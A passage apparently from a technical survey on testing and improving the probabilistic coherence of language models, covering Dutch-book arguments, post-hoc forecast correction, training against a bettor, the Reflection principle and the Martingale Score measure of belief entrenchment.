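Training on text rewards this difference. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two styles, its average penalty for predicting whether the author asserts the claim is 0.50. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would be consistent, but its average penalty would be 0.69. More data and a larger model should bring the probabilities closer to 0.8 and 0.2, so scale alone doesn't remove the contradiction.

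The theorem is also a problem for Goldstein's third premise. He argues that accurate prediction pushes word probabilities towards semantic coherence, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too. This is right within one style, since a mixture of two coherent authors' probabilities is itself coherent, but accurate prediction can push probabilities towards incoherence across styles.

In the corpus, style is evidence about who is writing, so a predictor that ignored it would predict worse. Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has conditioned on style correctly, and calls the result a mismatch between predicting text and assisting a user, because the user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

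The developer has to decide which differences in wording should not affect the model's answers. Andrews sensibly proposes that a tester assign the model one role, such as weather forecaster, require consistency within that role, and count contradictions between differently worded versions of a question as failures. Different prices may be justified when the model is playing two different characters.

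Dragonevskiy also says that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap, which is too strong mathematically. If training scored the model in both styles on whether a given claim was true, the best price would be the same in each, because the truth doesn't depend on the style. But Dragonevskiy's experiments, described below, suggest that this scoring may not be enough in practice.

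### Correcting the prices afterwards

A bettor's most profitable trades also show how to correct the prices. Paleka and colleagues used this idea to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects an ordinary forecaster's answers. Given a question, it writes a logically related one, gets the forecaster's price for each, and calculates the coherent prices to which the bettor's trades would move them. It then returns the corrected price for the original question.

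This doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it applies. Suppose the forecaster gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The program corrects the first estimate to about 0.55 using the second, but corrects the second to about 0.65 using the third, so the two still differ. Applying the program to its own output brings the estimates closer together, but this is expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and the researchers estimated that four levels of repetition would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, so they tested only a few versions.

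The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds of correction. Violations are average profits on the logarithmic measure.

| Rule used for correction | Violation of that rule | Average over all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003, 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
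| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting forecasts to satisfy one rule doesn't reliably reduce violations of the others or make the forecasts more accurate. In the clearest example, the negation version nearly eliminated contradictions between events and their negations and reduced several other kinds of violation. But the average violation of the conditional-probability rule rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the forecasts became less accurate.

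The expected-evidence version did much better, reducing both the average violation of all ten rules and the Brier score. The researchers had hoped for this because the rule makes the forecaster consider how a second event would affect the first. Another possible explanation is that each round averages in several more of the model's estimates, which tends to reduce error. Comparing this version with asking the original question more times and averaging the answers would help separate the two explanations.

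The worse Brier scores may seem to conflict with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, described earlier, that moving to the nearest coherent prices always improves the total score. The proof shows why there is no conflict. Let p be the list of original prices, r the nearest coherent list by squared distance, and w the list of actual outcomes, with 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that doesn't. Then

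|p − w|² = |p − r|² + |r − w|² + 2(p − r)·(r − w).

The coherent lists form a convex set, which contains w because a possible outcome is coherent. Since r is the nearest point of that set to p, the last term cannot be negative. If it were, moving from r a little way towards w would reach a coherent list closer to p. Replacing p with r therefore reduces the total squared error by at least |p − r|², whatever the outcome.

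The guarantee covers the total score across all the prices, but ArbitrageForecaster reports only one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 0.2 and its negation 0.5, and the event doesn't happen. The nearest coherent prices are 0.35 and 0.65. The total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.245, but the error on the original question roughly triples, from 0.04 to 0.1225. The correction can make a good forecast worse because it combines it with a bad one. ArbitrageForecaster also uses the logarithmic measure to choose its prices, so its guarantee applies to the total logarithmic score rather than the Brier score.

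The proof also requires the assumed logical relations to be true. If a system gives each of two parties a 40% chance and a programmer assumes that one of them must win, the correction raises both prices to 0.5. If neither wins, the total squared error rises from 0.32 to 0.50. The theorem doesn't apply here because the actual outcome was not in the set that the programmer treated as coherent. But Dragonevskiy points out that enforcing only some of the true relations cannot increase the total squared error, because the larger set of permitted prices still contains every real outcome.

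Dragonevskiy corrected the prices of a small untrained model on 206 sets of related factual claims. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for paraphrases. The fall is compatible with the theorem, because the share of correct answers doesn't measure how far each price is from the truth. If two wordings of a true claim have prices of 0.55 and 0.15, correction moves both to 0.35. The model then gets both wrong instead of one, but its total squared error falls from 0.925 to 0.845.

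In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) also propose correcting a model's answers after it has given them. According to Andrews, they found that contradictory probabilities and circular preferences left language models open to guaranteed losses, and used post-processing to reduce these losses. All such methods have the advantage of leaving the model unchanged. But the software has to query the model on the related questions every time, and it can remove only the contradictions it checks for.

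### Training against a bettor

Training could make a language model produce coherent prices without help. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes penalizing the model during training by the profit a bettor could guarantee from its prices. Like the test, this penalty can be calculated without knowing any outcomes. It also changes smoothly with the prices, so training can reward small improvements.

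Because the profit is zero exactly when the prices are coherent, a model with no penalty on a list of events has passed every possible test of coherence on that list. Correcting negation alone doesn't guarantee this, as ArbitrageForecaster's results show. Andrews suggests asking each question in several wordings, and perhaps having a second model look for questions that the first gets wrong. He says the penalty can only supplement other training, since a coherent model may still have terrible probabilities.

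Dragonevskiy's first training experiment shows the effect of penalizing incoherence when the other training is too weak. It used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with four runs for each method. The control runs trained the model only to answer factual questions. The other runs used the same facts but added a penalty equal to the most a bettor could profit from two kinds of contradiction, between the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation and between its probabilities for the same claim in two formats.

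The median profit from negation fell to 0.003 on claims the model hadn't seen in training, compared with 0.331 for the control runs. But two of the four runs lost the ability to work through chains of comparisons (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, is A taller than C?) and did no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found that a model could avoid the penalty without being informative, either by pricing everything at 0.5 or by being extremely confident in a consistent set of answers that had little to do with the truth.

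The next experiment added a scoring term, the squared difference between the price and the truth value, for claims whose truth was known. The term did not apply to invented claims, because 0.5 is a reasonable price for them. A later experiment kept the scoring term but removed the bettor, which separates the effects of the two.

| Training | Median profit from negation | Average profit between formats |
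|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and scoring | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, scoring and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Scoring alone removed more than half of the incoherence between claims and their negations, as expected, because it teaches the model that the two have opposite answers. Only the bettor reduced contradictions between formats, and a profit of 0.041 means that the model's two prices for the same claim still differed by about eight percentage points on average.

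The model showed no obvious loss of accuracy. It answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% after training on facts alone, and eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for avoiding collapse. The scoring term may not be the only reason, because the second experiment also reduced the weight of the bettor's penalty and kept the best version of the model from each run, judged partly by accuracy. The smaller penalty was probably not essential, since four runs with the original weight also did well, but choosing the best version could have hidden some collapses.

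Training against the bettor also made the model's chains of comparisons more coherent, although it hadn't targeted them. Training on facts alone made the model less coherent, raising the average profit from contradictory chains from 0.0036 to 0.020, while training with the bettor and scoring lowered it to 0.0015. In the first experiment, however, contradictions involving "A and B" barely changed from the untrained model's level.

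The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. Dragonevskiy tested it with a Russian phrase for negation that hadn't appeared in training. The median profit was 0.005, far below the control's 0.126 but well above the almost perfect result for the familiar phrase. The model's coherence therefore extended beyond the phrase used in training, but still depended partly on the wording.

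Results with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were less stable. In one of four runs, the model collapsed and answered only 51% of factual questions correctly. Two further runs reduced the bettor's penalty and two increased the scoring term, and none of these four collapsed. These results suggest that developers would need to adjust the balance between the penalty and the scoring term for each size of model, but four runs are too few to show how reliably that works.

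In these experiments a formula supplied the bettor's best trades, which is possible only when the developer knows which claims are related. Dragonevskiy also trained a small neural network to find the trades. The network had to divide its budget between four real contradictions and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim, without labels to distinguish them. By the end of training it put 75% of its budget on the real contradictions, up from about half, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the formula. The decoys came from the same templates as the rest of the questions, so finding contradictions in ordinary writing would be considerably harder.

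All these prices came from the probabilities of the first word of an answer, and even Goldstein accepts that those probabilities could be coherent. A model trained this way might still contradict itself when a user asks it to write down a percentage. To test for this, Dragonevskiy's bettor would have to trade against the written percentages, which are what most users would see.

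## Guaranteed loss from bets placed at different times

A system can quote coherent prices on each of two days and still be guaranteed to lose to a bettor who trades on both days. A set of bets that exploits this is called a *diachronic Dutch book*. The philosopher David Lewis devised the standard one, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

### Selling high and buying back low

One evening, a system gives a 50% chance that the barometer will fall overnight, and an 80% chance of rain the next day if it does. The system will see the barometer in the morning and, if it has fallen, will give rain only a 60% chance. Each set of prices is coherent on its own. The evening prices imply a 40% chance of a fall followed by rain, and the morning prices after a fall can be 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day.

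The problem is how the system moves between the two sets. Under the rule of *conditioning*, a system that learns E gives each event the probability it previously gave that event on the condition that E is true. Here, the probability of rain would be 0.8. If the system also gives rain a probability of 0.2 when the barometer doesn't fall, its overall evening price for rain is 0.5. A fall should raise that price by 0.3, but the system raises it by only 0.1.

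In the evening, the bettor sells the system two bets. The first costs 80 cents and pays $1 if it rains, but is refunded if the barometer doesn't fall. The second costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if the barometer falls. If the barometer does fall, the bettor buys back the first bet in the morning for 60 cents.

| System's trade | Barometer falls | Barometer doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional bet on rain for 80 cents | −$0.80 | $0 (refund) |
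| Sells it back for 60 cents | +$0.60 | No trade |
| Buys the barometer ticket for 10 cents | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Each trade is fair by the system's probabilities at the time, yet the system loses 10 cents whether or not the barometer falls, and the bettor doesn't need to wait to see if it rains. Without the barometer ticket, the system would lose 20 cents after a fall and nothing otherwise. The ticket spreads that loss evenly over the two cases. In general, the guaranteed loss is the gap between the two prices multiplied by the probability of the evidence, here 0.2 × 0.5. If the system overreacted and priced rain at 0.9 after a fall, the bettor would reverse every trade and make 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 cents.

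The bettor can also build the conditional bet from two ordinary tickets that cost 40 cents each. The first pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and the second pays the 80-cent refund if the barometer doesn't fall. The tester therefore doesn't have to ask for conditional prices.

### Why conditioning is safe

A system that updates by conditioning and has coherent evening prices cannot be led into a guaranteed loss by bets placed in the evening and the next morning. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, explains that a bettor can get any payoff from such a plan by betting only in the evening. Suppose the system will price rain at 0.8 in the morning if the barometer falls. Buying a rain ticket from it after a fall has the same payoffs as buying a conditional bet on rain the evening before at 0.8, refunded if the barometer does not fall. The bettor can replace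 every morning trade with an evening trade like this, and coherent evening prices allow no Dutch book.

This doesn't work against the system that moves to 0.6, because in the evening it sells the same conditional bet for 80 cents. Under the argument's assumptions, conditioning is the only updating rule that avoids a guaranteed loss.

### What the bettor needs to know

The bettor has to know the updating rule in the evening to decide whether to buy or sell the conditional bet and how large to make the barometer ticket.

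It also has to know what the system might learn. These possibilities must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will turn out to be true, as with "the barometer fell" and "the barometer didn't fall". If the possible pieces of evidence overlap, even a system that updates by conditioning can face a guaranteed loss, which matters for systems whose possible evidence nobody can list beforehand.

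*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) adds that the system must have no chance of mistaking its evidence. This condition is hard to meet with language models, which usually learn something because a sentence appears in their context. A model might price a bet on rain at 0.8 on the condition that the barometer falls, but at only 0.6 when a user says that it has fallen, because the user could be wrong. These prices can be consistent. For a fair comparison, the tester should ask in the evening for the price of the bet on the condition that the user sends that message.

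The last requirement is that the system trade on both occasions. Patrick Maher, developing an idea of Isaac Levi's, objected that a sensible person would foresee the loss and refuse the first bets. Skyrms replies that refusing doesn't help, because the bettor can still come back in the morning. If the barometer has fallen, the bettor offers the system 60 cents for a $1 ticket on rain, and the system accepts because it now thinks that price is fair. The evening before, however, the system values the same ticket at 80 cents if the barometer falls. It therefore expects a 0.5 chance of losing 20 cents, an average loss of 10 cents, which is the same amount it would lose by accepting all the bets. If the bettor adds a tiny bonus to every trade, the system prefers to accept them all and take the certain loss.

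Levi also asked why the bettor would come back. Skyrms points out that a bettor who started with the system's evening probabilities and then conditioned would value the rain ticket at 80 cents and gladly buy it for 60.

If the system refuses the evening bets, it loses only on average rather than for certain. If the barometer falls, the system loses 40 cents when it rains and gains 60 cents when it stays dry. Someone who dislikes certain losses more than risky ones might prefer this. The option to refuse hardly arises in a test scored in points, where the system has to quote prices on both occasions.

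### Trusting one's later opinion

Lewis's argument is about a rule for responding to evidence. In a 1984 paper, "Belief and the Will", the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the same kind of bets to argue for a principle about a person's opinion of her own future opinions. He called it *Reflection*. If P₀ is her probability today and P₁ her probability at some later time, it requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

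If she found out today that she would give rain a 70% chance tomorrow, she should give it a 70% chance now, treating her later self as an expert. If she doesn't, the bettor can use the trades from the barometer example, replacing "the barometer will fall" with "tomorrow's price for A will be r".

The principle has a useful consequence for someone who doesn't know what she will think tomorrow. Today's probability of A is an average over the prices she might quote tomorrow:

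P₀(A) = Σ P₀(P₁(A) = r) × P₀(A | P₁(A) = r), adding over every possible r.

Reflection says that the last factor equals r, so

P₀(A) = Σ P₀(P₁(A) = r) × r.

The right-hand side is her expectation today of the price she will quote tomorrow. Her probability today must therefore equal her expectation today of her probability tomorrow. This is the *martingale property*. It allows her to expect a large change, but not a rise or a fall on average.

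A system that conditions has this property in the barometer example. Its price for rain will move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages to its evening price of 0.5. The underreacting system's price will move to 0.6 or 0.2, which averages to 0.4, so the system can predict that its price will fall by 0.1 on average.

The bettor can exploit this without using a conditional bet. In the evening, the bettor sells the system a $1 ticket on rain for 50 cents. In the morning, the bettor buys it back for 60 cents if the barometer has fallen and 20 cents if it hasn't, so the system gains 10 cents or loses 30. To make the two results equal, the bettor also sells the system, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the barometer doesn't fall. The system then loses 10 cents in both cases, which is the drop in the price of the rain ticket that it could foresee.

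The martingale property is weaker than Reflection. For example, suppose a forecaster's price for rain will be either 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow, with equal probability. She knows that she overreacts, so today she gives rain a 70% chance if tomorrow's price is 0.9 and a 30% chance if it is 0.1. Her price today is 0.5, the average of tomorrow's two possible prices. She satisfies the martingale property but violates Reflection, and a bettor can profit from the gap between 0.7 and 0.9. A test that measures only the average change in price would miss her overreaction.

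### Failing to learn from silence

*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes a subtler way to break the rule. A forecaster prices heads at 0.5 before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she will learn this and raise her price to 1, but if it lands tails, she will learn nothing and stay at 0.5. Her expected price after the toss is therefore 0.75, although her price before it is 0.5.

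The bettor buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If her price the next day is 1, the bettor does nothing and collects the dollar. If her price is still 0.5, the coin must have landed tails, so the bettor sells two worthless tickets on heads to her for 50 cents each. It makes 50 cents either way. The bettor doesn't need to see the coin because it can infer the result from her price.

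She should have noticed that hearing nothing meant tails. Zollman and Dorst consider two explanations for why she didn't. One is that her opinions are unstable. Beforehand, she was sure she would hear if the coin landed heads, but afterwards she takes seriously the possibility that it landed heads and she didn't hear. The other is that she doesn't know her own probabilities. In that case, she could notice that she was about to quote 0.5, work out that the coin had landed tails, and correct her price before the bettor could use it.

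If the bettor can respond to the second forecaster's prices, she must either correct herself or face a guaranteed loss. If it has to decide in advance which bets to offer on each day, she no longer faces a guaranteed loss, but the forecaster with unstable opinions still does. Zollman and Dorst leave open which version of the game is the right test for someone who is unsure what her own opinions are.

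Their example also shows that some ways of becoming consistent are harmful. If she raised her price today to 0.75 and would keep that price after tails, her expected price would become 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. She would have to keep raising it until it reached 1, which would mean being certain of heads before anyone had tossed the coin. She could instead ignore the news of heads and always answer 0.5, which satisfies Reflection but throws away information. Zollman and Dorst argue that, for the forecaster who doesn't know her own probabilities, this is worse than carrying on as before, because judged by her current probabilities, her inconsistent later self would make decisions at least as good in every situation as if she ignored the news, and better in some.

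### Foreseen forgetting and foreseen impairment

Reflection is a bad rule for people who expect to become less reliable. In William Talbott's example, a woman has just eaten spaghetti. A year from now she will have forgotten the meal and will know only that she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so she will put the probability that she ate it tonight at 0.1. If she knows this, then under Reflection her probability should already be 0.1, but she remembers the meal and gives it 0.99. A bettor could sell her a ticket for 99 cents tonight that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti, then buy it back for 10 cents in a year. She would be certain to lose 89 cents, even though her only fault is ordinary forgetting.

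David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. A man about to take it should not conclude that he can probably fly. But if the bettor buys a ticket on his flying from him for a cent before the drug takes effect and sells it back for 99 cents afterwards, the man loses 98 cents. Ulysses faced the same problem because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to sail towards them. He could have made his opinions consistent by deciding beforehand that it would be safe to sail towards them if he heard the song. Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality doesn't require this, because consistency can do more harm than good.

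Even the possibility of a damaged memory can be enough to expose someone to a guaranteed loss. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the voyage with false memories of the mountains. He is taken through the mountains and, on the way, is certain of his route. When he arrives, his memories will be genuine, but he won't be able to tell, so he will give the mountain route a probability of only 0.5.

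These cases have led philosophers to restrict the principle. Briggs proves that it holds for someone who is certain that she will condition on true evidence, given further idealisations such as knowing her own present probabilities. Neither the spaghetti eater nor the man who takes LSQ has that certainty. For anyone who lacks it, Briggs replaces r with r − D, where D is the amount by which the person expects her later probability to exceed what it would have been had she conditioned on true evidence.

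Briggs applies this to a magician called Persi, who will announce the result of a fair coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, but he is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he says. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so the right probability is 0.95. You will assign a probability of 1, so D is 0.05. Since you have a 50% chance of hearing heads, a bettor could guarantee a profit of $0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 cents, on a $1 ticket. A forecaster who expects to make only small mistakes should therefore nearly obey Reflection, and a bettor can make only a little from her.

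Not every expected change of mind is an exception. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a breakthrough. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens thinks she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs disagrees, and is right if the scientist expects the evidence to be true and her reaction to it to be sound. In that case, expecting good evidence against her hypothesis already gives her a reason to be less confident in it.

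Critics had raised cases like that of Ulysses, and van Fraassen (1995) answered them with an argument that doesn't depend on Dutch books. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) treats the original principle as one about learning and other favourable changes, and adds a similar backward-looking principle.

### Two times and two people

Christensen draws a more radical conclusion from his example. He accepts that a Dutch book reveals inconsistency when one person sets all the prices at one time. But he thinks someone who believes a claim on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday has merely changed her mind, which is no more objectionable than two people disagreeing. If Ann prices rain at 0.8 and Bob prices it at 0.6, a bettor can buy a ticket from Bob, sell it to Ann and make 20 cents whatever the weather, but this doesn't show that either of them is irrational.

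Skyrms answers that the argument tests what he calls an epistemic strategy, meaning today's prices together with a rule for changing them, rather than a pair of opinions. The system in the barometer example has both parts in the evening, when it prices rain after a fall at 0.8 and plans to price it at 0.6 once the barometer has fallen. Ann and Bob have no such joint plan.

This is a good answer, although the conflict is milder than having two prices for the same ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the planned price is one the system will have after learning the evidence, not its present conditional price.

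Briggs gives a more practical reason to care about agreement over time. People use their opinions to plan, and they couldn't do so if their earlier and later selves agreed no better than strangers. Suppose a farmer decides in the evening to cancel the next day's harvest if the barometer falls, because the system estimates that rain would then be 80% likely. If the barometer falls but the system's morning estimate is 60%, and she is willing to harvest at 60%, she will reverse her decision on the same evidence she had planned for. Conditioning prevents this reversal while still allowing her to change her mind about rain.

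These replies defend conditioning, but they also have to explain why the woman who forgets her dinner is not irrational. Christopher Hitchcock suggested considering what the bettor needs to know. To exploit her forgetting, the bettor may have to remember something she doesn't, which seems unfair. But the man who takes LSQ forgets nothing, so the suggestion doesn't cover his case.

Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from *self-doubt*, or suspecting oneself of incoherence. On this view, someone who plans not to condition loses money on the bets against her in every possible world. Someone who violates Reflection would avoid a loss in some worlds where her beliefs were different, so the bets against her show only that she doubts herself. Anna Mahtani objects that this test wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Her own alternative does not count violating Reflection as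 incoherent, but it leaves open whether the argument for conditioning works.

Simon Huttegger has a simpler proposal that suits a betting test better. He accepts that every violation of Reflection falls short of an ideal of consistency, but says that falling short may be the most reasonable option in bad circumstances. The tester could then infer from a guaranteed loss that something is wrong with the way a system's opinions change. She couldn't infer whether to correct today's price, which is the good one in the spaghetti case, or tomorrow's.

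### When the bettor doesn't know the rule

Van Fraassen pointed out that Lewis's strategy doesn't work against someone who has not committed to how she will respond to the evidence. Suppose the bettor makes its evening trades assuming that the system will price rain at 0.6 if the barometer falls. If the barometer falls and the price turns out to be 0.8, the bettor makes nothing by buying back the conditional bet and loses 10 cents on the barometer ticket. If the price is 0.9, buying back the bet costs it another 10 cents. It could keep its side of the bet instead, but then its profit would depend on whether it rains.

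But the bettor doesn't need to know the exact price. If it knows only that the system will price rain at 0.7 or less after a fall, it can sell the same conditional bet and, for 5 cents, a barometer ticket that pays 10 cents. The system then loses at least 5 cents whatever happens. The guarantee depends on the smallest gap the bettor can count on between 0.8 and the later price, so there is no guarantee if the later price could be on either side of 0.8.

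The bettor can also manage without a rule if the system will quote prices for its own future prices. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that the barometer will fall and that it will then price rain at 0.6, and an 80% chance of rain if both happen. The bettor makes its conditional bet depend on both happening, and sells the system a ticket for 6 cents that pays 20 cents if they do. The system is then certain to lose 6 cents, even if it changes its price in some other way.

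Without such information, a change from 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't create a Dutch book. The system may have corrected a mistake in its evening price overnight. Skyrms accepts that Lewis's argument shows only that a person who commits to an updating rule in this kind of situation should choose conditioning, not that anyone must have such a rule.

A tester can often find out a language model's updating rule by running the same model many times. She tells it in some runs that the barometer has fallen and in others that it hasn't, and each time asks for the price of a bet on rain. If the answers after a fall range from 0.55 to 0.7 over many runs, she can be fairly confident that the model's price after a fall will be at least 0.1 below its conditional price, although a later answer could be outside that range. She can't do this if the developer retrains the model between the two days, or if the evidence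 is something nobody thought of beforehand. In those cases she can still collect many price changes and check whether they tend to go in a predictable direction, but the result would be statistical.

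## Testing whether changes of belief are predictable

A tester who doesn't know a system's updating rule can look for a pattern in how its prices change. If prices above 0.5 usually rise later and prices below 0.5 usually fall, anyone who knew the starting prices could have predicted the direction. A coherent system's current price must equal its own expectation of its later price, so it should not expect such a drift.

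### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues reduce the pattern to one number. They take a system's probability at one step of its reasoning and at a later step, and fit a straight line:

later − earlier = β₀ + β₁ × earlier + error.

The slope β₁ is the *Martingale Score*. Suppose a system starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and moves to 0.17, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.83. The changes are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, so the slope is 0.1. If the same pattern held at every step, a probability of 0.7 would reach 0.82 after five steps. He et al. call a positive slope *belief entrenchment*, because beliefs move further in the direction they already lean.

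The slope alone doesn't quite establish that, so the tester needs to look at β₀ as well. If a probability of 0.8 fell to 0.78 and one of 0.2 fell to 0.12, the slope would also be 0.1, though the system would have become less sure of the more likely event. A system that added five percentage points to every probability would have a slope of zero and perfectly predictable changes.

The experiments covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their views), and predicted from abstracts and reviews whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They received either no special instruction, an instruction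 to question their own view, or an instruction to argue only for it. Combining the six models, three tasks and three instruction conditions gives 54 setups for each way of reasoning.

| Questions | Chain of thought: positive slopes | Average slope | Debate: positive slopes | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.04 | 6 of 18 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.10 | 17 of 18 | 0.07 |
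| Paper reviews | 15 of 18 | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.14 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive, 48 of them significantly so. With debate, 41 were positive, but only 15 significantly so, and none of those 15 were in forecasting. He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. This fits the results for forecasts and opinions, but on paper reviews the average slope was more than twice as high with debate as with chain of thought. DeepSeek R1 was the only one of the six models trained to reason at length. On opinions with chain of thought, its average slope was less than half that of the others. The study didn't examine such models systematically, and all six are now old.

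In forecasting with chain of thought, the special instructions had the expected effect. The average slope was 0.02 for models told to question their views, 0.03 for those given no special instruction and 0.06 for those told to argue for one side. On paper reviews, however, all three negative slopes came from models told to argue only for their existing belief.

How the study measured beliefs may explain this oddity. The study prompted the judge model to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including an initial estimate before the first step of reasoning. The score therefore describes how the judge's opinion changed as it read the reasoning, and the judge may not have started with the belief that the system went on to defend.

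The prompt also showed the judge all the steps at once. It told the judge to use only the steps up to each point, but looking ahead could by itself produce a positive slope. If the reasoning ended in a confident yes, the judge might fill in 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and if it ended in a confident no, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first figures would then seem to predict the changes even if the system had no initial leaning. Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out, because the other models and the human raters had the same task, but showing the judge one step at a time would rule it out.

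### Coherent systems with predictable changes

Even with perfect measurements, a positive slope does not necessarily mean that a system is incoherent, because the regression uses the changes in belief that actually happen, while the martingale property is about the changes the system expects.

Suppose a system prices rain at 0.6 on half of all mornings and at 0.4 on the rest, then receives a radar image at noon. On a 0.6 morning, it assigns equal probability to the image raising its price to 0.8 or lowering it to 0.4, which averages 0.6. On a 0.4 morning, it assigns equal probability to its price moving to 0.6 or 0.2. The system updates by conditioning, so its prices allow no Dutch book.

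But the system is underconfident, and it rains on 84% of the days when its morning price is 0.6. By the system's own figures, a favourable image appears on two-thirds of rainy days and a quarter of dry ones, so it appears on 0.84 × 2/3 + 0.16 × 1/4, or 60%, of these days. Their average noon price is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the system's morning prices of 0.4 are wrong by the same amount in the other direction, the average noon price on those days is 0.36. The slope is (0.04 + 0.04) / 0.2 = 0.4, which is higher than any score He and colleagues found. A bettor who knew the climate could profit from these changes on average, but not with certainty. An overconfident system would have a negative slope for the same reason.

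He et al. cite Molavi's *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. But Molavi's own condition for observed beliefs to be consistent with Bayes' rule is much weaker, because it lets people have mistaken expectations about the evidence. For an event that either happens or doesn't, any average later price satisfies this condition as long as the starting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster's price rises from 0.6 to 0.7 every time. She may have thought that bad news, which would lower it to 0.5, was equally likely. This explanation becomes less plausible with repetition, because she should notice that the bad news never comes.

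*The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) separates coherence from agreement with reality, but a regression on observed changes in belief tests the two together. This remains a problem when a model reasons without outside evidence, as in He and colleagues' forecasting tests. The model's first answer may use too little of the information available to it, and writing out the reasoning may draw on more of that information.

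### What the link with accuracy adds

Known outcomes help to distinguish stubbornness from underconfidence. Suppose a system predictably moves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a group of questions. If 84% of the events happen, the move improves its Brier score from 0.192 to 0.136. If only 60% happen, the move worsens its score from 0.24 to 0.28, even though it is just as predictable.

He et al. found that setups with larger Martingale Scores in absolute value tended to have worse Brier scores. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. In forecasting with chain of thought, their fitted line gives a score slightly below that for a system with a slope of zero, and above it for a system with a slope of 0.04. The relationship remained after they allowed for differences between models, prompts, domains and ways of reasoning.

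This favours their explanation over harmless underconfidence, at least for forecasting. It doesn't establish their claim that entrenchment caused the errors, because a model that has little information and reasons its way to extreme answers will do badly on both measures. They also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. They acknowledge that they did not show a link with accuracy for paper reviews.

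### Noise in the first reading

Random measurement error lowers the slope. Suppose a system's real belief stays at 0.4 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest. The tester measures each belief twice, and each reading is randomly 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. A first reading of 0.7 can only come from a belief of 0.6, so the second reading will average 0.6, and the belief will seem to fall by 0.1. After a first reading of 0.3, the belief will seem to rise by 0.1 on average, and after a first reading of 0.5, it will show no average change. The slope is −0.5, even though no belief has changed.

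Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, give the general formula. If a system's real changes are unpredictable, its real beliefs have variance V and the independent reading errors have variance σ², the measured slope approaches

−σ² / (V + σ²).

In the example, both variances are 0.01, which gives −0.5. The error enters the starting value with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign, so the two seem to be related.

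This bias cannot explain He and colleagues' positive slopes. If the judge's errors were independent, the true slopes would be higher than the reported ones. But noise could have produced the slightly negative slopes for debates about forecasts, so those are hard to interpret.

Akke and colleagues remove the bias by using a third, earlier reading. With readings b₁, b₂ and b₃ in that order, the corrected slope is

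Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The error in b₁ has no connection with the errors in b₂ and b₃, so the false relationship disappears. For the system that never changed its mind, the corrected slope is zero.

### Movement and uncertainty

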